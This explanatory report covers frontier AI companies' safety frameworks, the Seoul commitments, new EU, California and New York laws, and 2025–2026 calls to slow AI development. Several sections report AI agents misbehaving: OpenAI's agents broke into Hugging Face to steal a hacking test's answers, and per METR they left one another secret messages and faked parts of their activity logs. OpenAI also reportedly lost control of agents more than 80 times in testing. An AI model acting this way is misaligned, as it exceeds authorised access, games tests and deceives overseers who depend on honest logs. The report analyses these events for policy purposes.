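The table shows the rules of five large signatories as they stood in December 2025. It draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which sets the clauses side by side, and on the comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Company | Stopping development | Stopping release | Treatment of rivals |
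|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May continue if it judges the risk acceptable | Same test | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to competitors' models |
| Meta | Stops if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | No release of a model that gives significant help towards such a scenario | The word "uniquely" makes the rule depend on what other tools can do |
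| Microsoft | Pauses if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Same rule | Not mentioned in the rule |
| Amazon | No promise to stop | No release above a threshold without adequate safeguards | Not mentioned in the rule |
| xAI | "May" temporarily shut down a system | Numerical limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty | Not mentioned in the rule |

Microsoft makes the plainest promise, though it decides for itself what counts as sufficient. Meta describes its procedure in more detail. If a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether other obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting materials, would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to its scenarios and rates the model again. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate safeguards. Meta's framework covers only hacking and chemical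 and biological weapons, so a model that was dangerous in some other way would not trigger the pause.

Google DeepMind gives examples of when a model that has reached a dangerous level is still acceptable, such as when its security matches that of similar models. Because these are only examples, Google can also accept a model on other grounds, so outsiders cannot predict what would make the company stop.

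xAI's limits are easier to check. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in less than half of a test called MASK. But the second limit is so loose that a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

Rules that depend on rivals' models can weaken one another. Suppose one company releases a model that lets amateurs carry out a serious cyberattack. A second company's equally dangerous model no longer enables the attack "uniquely", so a rule like Meta's would not stop it. A third company can then point out that its own model adds little to the risk from the first two. Each company has followed its rules, yet amateurs now have three dangerous models. Fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage, as the Frontier Model Forum has argued, but the signatories accepted this disadvantage in Seoul when they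 promised to stop without making an exception for rivals.

Google and xAI both loosened their frameworks in 2025. Version 2.0 of Google's framework defined one level of danger as AI progress speeding up substantially, such as to double the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 compares progress with unspecified "historical rates". In the same version, Google merged two thresholds for hacking into one, stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions, and introduced the comparison with competitors' risk. The framework still covers an unusually wide range of dangers, including harmful manipulation, which most other companies' frameworks leave out.

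xAI's February draft promised outside testing of its safeguards, and its August version says only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may do so. The draft had also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for hacking, and in August xAI removed them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. If that is right, both also fell short of the Seoul promise to publish reasons.

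### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerned safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Within days it made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

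Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It would not say whether British or American government testers had examined the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said that the release was "experimental" and the model card would follow when the model was ready for full production.

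A short model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* noted that Google reported in them that the model had passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. That threshold is set below the dangerous level, which Google concluded the model had not reached. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them.

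PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office. It accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises (PauseAI, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, 2025). On 29 August it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, signed by 60 members of the British parliament, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust".

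They did not ask Google to pause. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, lists three requests:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company calls it experimental.
- It should publish safety reports on a set timetable for every release.
- It should name the government bodies and independent testers involved and give the dates of their tests.

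Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It also told TIME that the outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

Google has a fair defence on the delay. The companies promised in Seoul to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, but they did not say when. They also promised to consider outside test results, such as those from their home governments, only "as appropriate", and Google's home government is that of the United States. Late access for the British institute was therefore disappointing but not clearly a breach.

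Google's silence about outside testing is harder to excuse. The last of the eight points requires companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved in assessing their models. Google did not answer a direct question about this in April and named its testers only in August, under pressure. Calling the release experimental does not justify the silence either, because reporting is meant to inform the people exposed to a model, and by then anyone could use it.

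Companies other than Google also had gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a report on it by late August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby, and that "voluntary commitments are just not working". While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said he would require companies to share their safety tests, but the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation.

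### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks commit the companies to do. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose head, Simeon Campos, was a co-author and had attacked Anthropic's first policy in 2023. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

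Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. No company earned more than half the available marks for its promise to halt development, and eight earned a quarter or less.

Some of the low scores concern promises the companies made in Seoul. They had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but most frameworks use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful. They had also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented how it had decided what level of risk to accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic had not explained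 how it defined its thresholds for biological and other weapons, and that it shared its detailed list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations.

Whether 18% is alarming depends on the standard. Stelling and colleagues describe theirs as aspirational, and aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. To show what is feasible now, they calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. This figure is probably a little low, because their best possible score for risk analysis is 28%, the same as OpenAI's actual score, even though several companies beat OpenAI on individual criteria in that group. Correcting it would strengthen their argument that the companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

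A more serious objection is that the scores measure what companies write, not what they do. xAI got credit for promising to publish its risk assessments and then released Grok 4 without a model card. As with the scores for the White House commitments, companies get no credit for good practices they do not publish. Smaller developers can also easily make generous promises if they are unlikely to build a dangerous model soon, which may be why companies outside the leading five had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

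The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) avoids part of the problem by looking beyond the frameworks. Its 33 indicators in six areas include what companies publish about their tests. The institute organised the pause letter, so it is hardly neutral, but its criticisms are specific. It gave Meta credit for the only thresholds based on outcomes, but thought Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and left it unclear who makes the decisions. The institute found that xAI did not specify what safeguards would follow if a model crossed a threshold. It also judged that outside reviews across the industry were far from independent.

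The institute rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Google does better when assessors count its safety research and test reports than when they count only firm promises. The promises are more relevant for predicting what a company will do when stopping is expensive, but they can change quickly. The framework that Stelling and colleagues ranked highest, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, contained a pause clause that Anthropic has since removed.

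## Promises that became law in Europe, California and New York

Companies that ignored the Seoul commitments faced no penalty. Laws in the European Union, California and New York have since made parts of those commitments legal requirements. All three require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks and report serious incidents. None requires a general pause, and the two American laws let a company rewrite its own safety rules.

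### Europe's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before the pause letter, but legislators worked out its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in later negotiations. ChatGPT's success and the letter may both have influenced those negotiations.

The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. New models have had to meet these rules since 2 August 2025, while older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

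The Act does not specify the details, so thirteen independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, set an acceptable level of risk, and go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. Of all these rules, this requirement is the closest to a pause clause. The company still chooses the level, but it cannot remove the procedure from its framework without departing from the Code.

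The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral also signed, although by December 2025 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

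The Commission could not force anyone to comply until 2 August 2026. Amendments postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models began on time, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

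The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It first used its formal powers in August, when the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Information requests are the mildest of the new powers, and the office has few people to use the stronger ones. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

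### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026.

In the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made its central idea, safety frameworks, "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate bill that amended RAISE contains almost the same passage. The companies' frameworks and the Seoul commitments that spread them therefore explain the content of these laws much better than the pause letter does.

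| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Required of companies that sign the Code's safety chapter | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
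| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, or 3%, under the European rules.

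Both states also require a public report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. The largest developers must include summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk and explain how far outsiders were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report dangers. New York removed similar protections from its law but gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

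Both laws are weaker than earlier versions. The original RAISE Act prohibited a company from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required yearly outside audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law dropped the prohibition and the audits and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The prohibition was the most important loss for anyone who wanted a legal limit on dangerous models, because it applied regardless of what a company had written in its own framework.

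In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical", and Governor Newsom vetoed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, tried again with SB 53. By mid-2025 that bill also required yearly audits, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

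### Changing a framework under the law

Both state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, and neither state decides how safe a model must be.

Suppose a company's framework forbids it to release a model that is very good at hacking unless a certain safeguard is working. If the company releases such a model without the safeguard, it owes a penalty. If it deletes the rule first, the release is legal. The company then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, which nobody has to approve. Its report on the model, due by the day of release, must describe how the company followed the framework and must not be misleading. Outsiders would probably notice the change quickly.

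These duties still go further than the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for safety reports. A company that reported on a new frontier model as late as Google did on Gemini 2.5 Pro would violate SB 53. Calling the release experimental, as Google did, would probably not excuse the delay, because the law exempts only access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company that materially loosens its framework, as Google and xAI did in 2025, now has to publish its reasons.

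But the law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its pause clause. Anthropic removed the clause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law could have required at most an explanation, which Anthropic gave anyway.

The laws may discourage clear promises. A company that writes "we will halt training if a model can do X" creates a rule that a court can enforce, while one that writes "we may consider a halt" risks almost nothing. This effect is probably small because the penalties are so low. Higher penalties would deter more violations, but they would also give companies a stronger reason to be vague, unless governments required some specific commitments.

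### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI was the first company publicly accused of breaking SB 53. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having High hacking capability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

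OpenAI replied that it was confident it had followed the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. Its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

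The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of independent work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, did not think the text was ambiguous. Even if it was, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release instead of explaining in the model's safety report what the text meant.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. Only the state's Attorney General can bring such a case, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to have been no public decision on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB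 53 requires a company only to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

If a court strictly interpreted the framework's rule on halting development, OpenAI's decision to continue part of the work on Astra would also have violated SB 53.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

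This is because of how the law defines a "critical safety incident". The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The attack involved none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

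When Arnold and Llerena wrote *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) in July, they thought it unclear whether the attack met that definition. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, which had investigated inside the company, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to show than it was when Snow spoke, but the need to show a higher risk of catastrophe would remain a serious obstacle.

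Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition defeats its own purpose, because a state may be unable to tell whether an incident was deceptive or alarming until it has a report. They would require reports of any event that reveals unexpected abilities or security failures, even if it hurt nobody. New York's new office could move toward such a rule, since it has the power to add reporting requirements. In California, only the legislature can widen the definition. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's audits would at least have given outsiders a right to inspect the company, whereas METR needed OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

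California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway on 16 November, for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, the profits from any misconduct, and court orders. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

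The suit could make voluntary promises more binding than SB 53 does. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, and a company cannot undo a past deception by rewriting its framework. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that every major lab has had trouble with misbehaving agents and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

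### The companies' lobbying

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity rules, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

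OpenAI may have had more than one motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, but that the public might need them anyway. OpenAI had made the same point about costs in 2025, when it warned Newsom that young companies could not absorb the burden of state rules. It was also asking the state to require something it had already begun to do. A company worried about slowing down alone would want such a law because it would put the same burden on its rivals.

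Company leaders have also begun to propose laws, as Dario Amodei did with five principles for legislation. In September 2026, Wiener and Alex Bores, who had already written the California law and New York's RAISE Act, joined an Illinois legislator in asking the companies for a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

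### Attempts to override the states

Federal law takes precedence over state law, so Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In 2025, Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, a period later shortened to five. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. House leaders then considered adding a similar measure to the yearly defence bill, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to object.

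President Donald Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. David Sacks, its AI adviser, said 50 different sets of rules would "stifle innovation", according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and by May much of the work it called for had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

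Some later proposals would have replaced state rules with stricter federal ones. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on how companies build AI for three years. It would also require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires audits, so on that point the draft was stricter than the state laws it would have frozen.

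The pair introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. An industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still wants one national rulebook, and estimates that overriding the states would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI will spread. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to any three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on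 AI Regulation* (2026).

Both state laws remain in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely.

### A law that would require a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

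The Act would meet both of the pause letter's distinctive demands within the United States, because all labs would have to stop development together. A lab would no longer have to trust its rivals to slow down, or decide for itself whether its models were too dangerous. But American law cannot bind developers in China, so Schmidt's objection would still apply. Wiener has not called for a full pause either, and told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download capable models, many of them from abroad.

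*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in November by the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the Act would ban systems already in use. How much the Act would prohibit depends on the list of precursor traits. A broad list could outlaw useful products, while a narrow one might not apply until a dangerous system was nearly finished.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

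## The 2026 calls to slow down and the promise to admit outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. OpenAI said it would do the same. Both promises came out of a new round of calls to slow AI development. Many of these calls came from the leading labs' own staff and chief executives, whereas most of those in 2023 had come from outside the labs. Sanders and Casar also proposed banning superintelligence by law in September 2026.

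### A proposed ban and the remarks at Davos

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but none of the leading labs' chief executives did.

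The letter had asked for a six-month pause, whereas the statement set no end date. But the letter would have stopped training that labs were about to begin. The statement concerned superintelligence, which nobody had built, and included no test for recognising it, so a lab could fully agree with the statement and still train its next model.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and the 64% combines people who want a ban with people who want proof first, but the gap between 64% and 5% is too large for the poll's wording alone to explain.

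At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Dario Amodei, also at Davos, thought rival countries made an enforceable agreement very hard to reach. But he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be mainly between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. This supports Grace's suspicion that the labs' leaders are freer to slow down than they say.

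These conference remarks were not promises, and both depended on what others did. Amodei was more pessimistic in an essay later that month. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

### What the labs' employees asked for

The mood changed over the next six months, mostly because of what the labs disclosed about their own work. On 4 June Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without much human oversight. Axios called Anthropic the first leading lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Just over three months earlier, Anthropic had deleted its promise to pause on its own. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at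 least one other company during a test.

About a week later, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Its only request was for the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

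The statement asks for the ability to slow down later. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, it does not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they signed as individuals and addressed their request to a government. The statement therefore commits no company to anything, and a lab could speed up even if its whole leadership had signed.

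The request was still sensible because such tools could let rival labs check on one another. The 2023 letter had called for a verifiable pause but gave no method for verifying it.

The signatories disagreed about how to use such tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

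The number of signatures kept growing. In a later post, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI safety researcher Jasmine Wang put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. If that is about right, around nine in ten did not sign, though some of them may have agreed with the statement.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly but vaguely. According to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was not purely an employee revolt. OpenAI's involvement may also help explain why the statement asked so little of the companies.

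### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In January, he had considered even a substantial slowdown untenable.

Amodei still thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

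This is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but the pause proposed in the letter was also meant to allow time to write shared safety rules, arrange outside audits and set up regulators. None of that required a model capable of deception. Amodei himself writes that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", which would have been equally true in 2023.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic,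 and urged every lab to act as if the attack had been its own.

Anthropic was also under pressure from its own staff. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Jon Benton had recently quit and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly. Amodei did not list the resignations among his reasons. Coxon's drew wide attention, including from lawmakers, so it may have influenced when Amodei published, but a plan this detailed was probably already under way.

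### What Anthropic bound itself to

Under Amodei's plan, which he calls "pacing", companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He specifies that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models and the way they are trained | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
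| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Several competing companies, with help from governments |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and ways to verify them | The United States, China and others |

Anthropic promised only to admit the evaluators. The limits on speed belong to the second step, which requires its rivals to take part, and Amodei proposed no figure for them. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise in full while speeding up, even though the essay's main point is that "we must slow the pace".

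The promise was still worth making. Amodei presented the evaluators as the way to verify any later agreement on pacing. He also conceded that Anthropic's own safety reports, even at hundreds of pages, were not enough. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### The replies, and the problem of antitrust law

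Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called the commitment to give evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said "we will do the same", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that labs review one another's models before release. Musk's company rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted.

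Hassabis thought that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. He connected the essay to his own July proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release, an idea that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had all endorsed. The policy professional Aditya Sinha wrote in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, that a plan for an industry self-regulator collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called President Trump to object. They argued that the plan would entrench the three leading labs. If Sinha is right, Musk's public support for oversight is weak evidence of what he will accept in practice.

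Of the three replies, only Altman's contained a specific promise. None of the men named a rate of progress or a date for slowing down.

An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers usually pay more for less. A joint decision to improve AI models more slowly could look like such an agreement, whatever the motive. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sinha's column describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace.

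The law is an obstacle to the kind of deal that would solve the collective action problem, but it does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself, publishing its plans or admitting inspectors. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, was legally right when he objected that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down.

### The objections to pacing

Some opponents thought slowing down was a mistake. Three days after the essay appeared, Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, where Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave the opposite advice: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) carried the Guardian's report of the exchange. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to compete with one another, so Huang had an obvious financial interest in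 opposing a slowdown.

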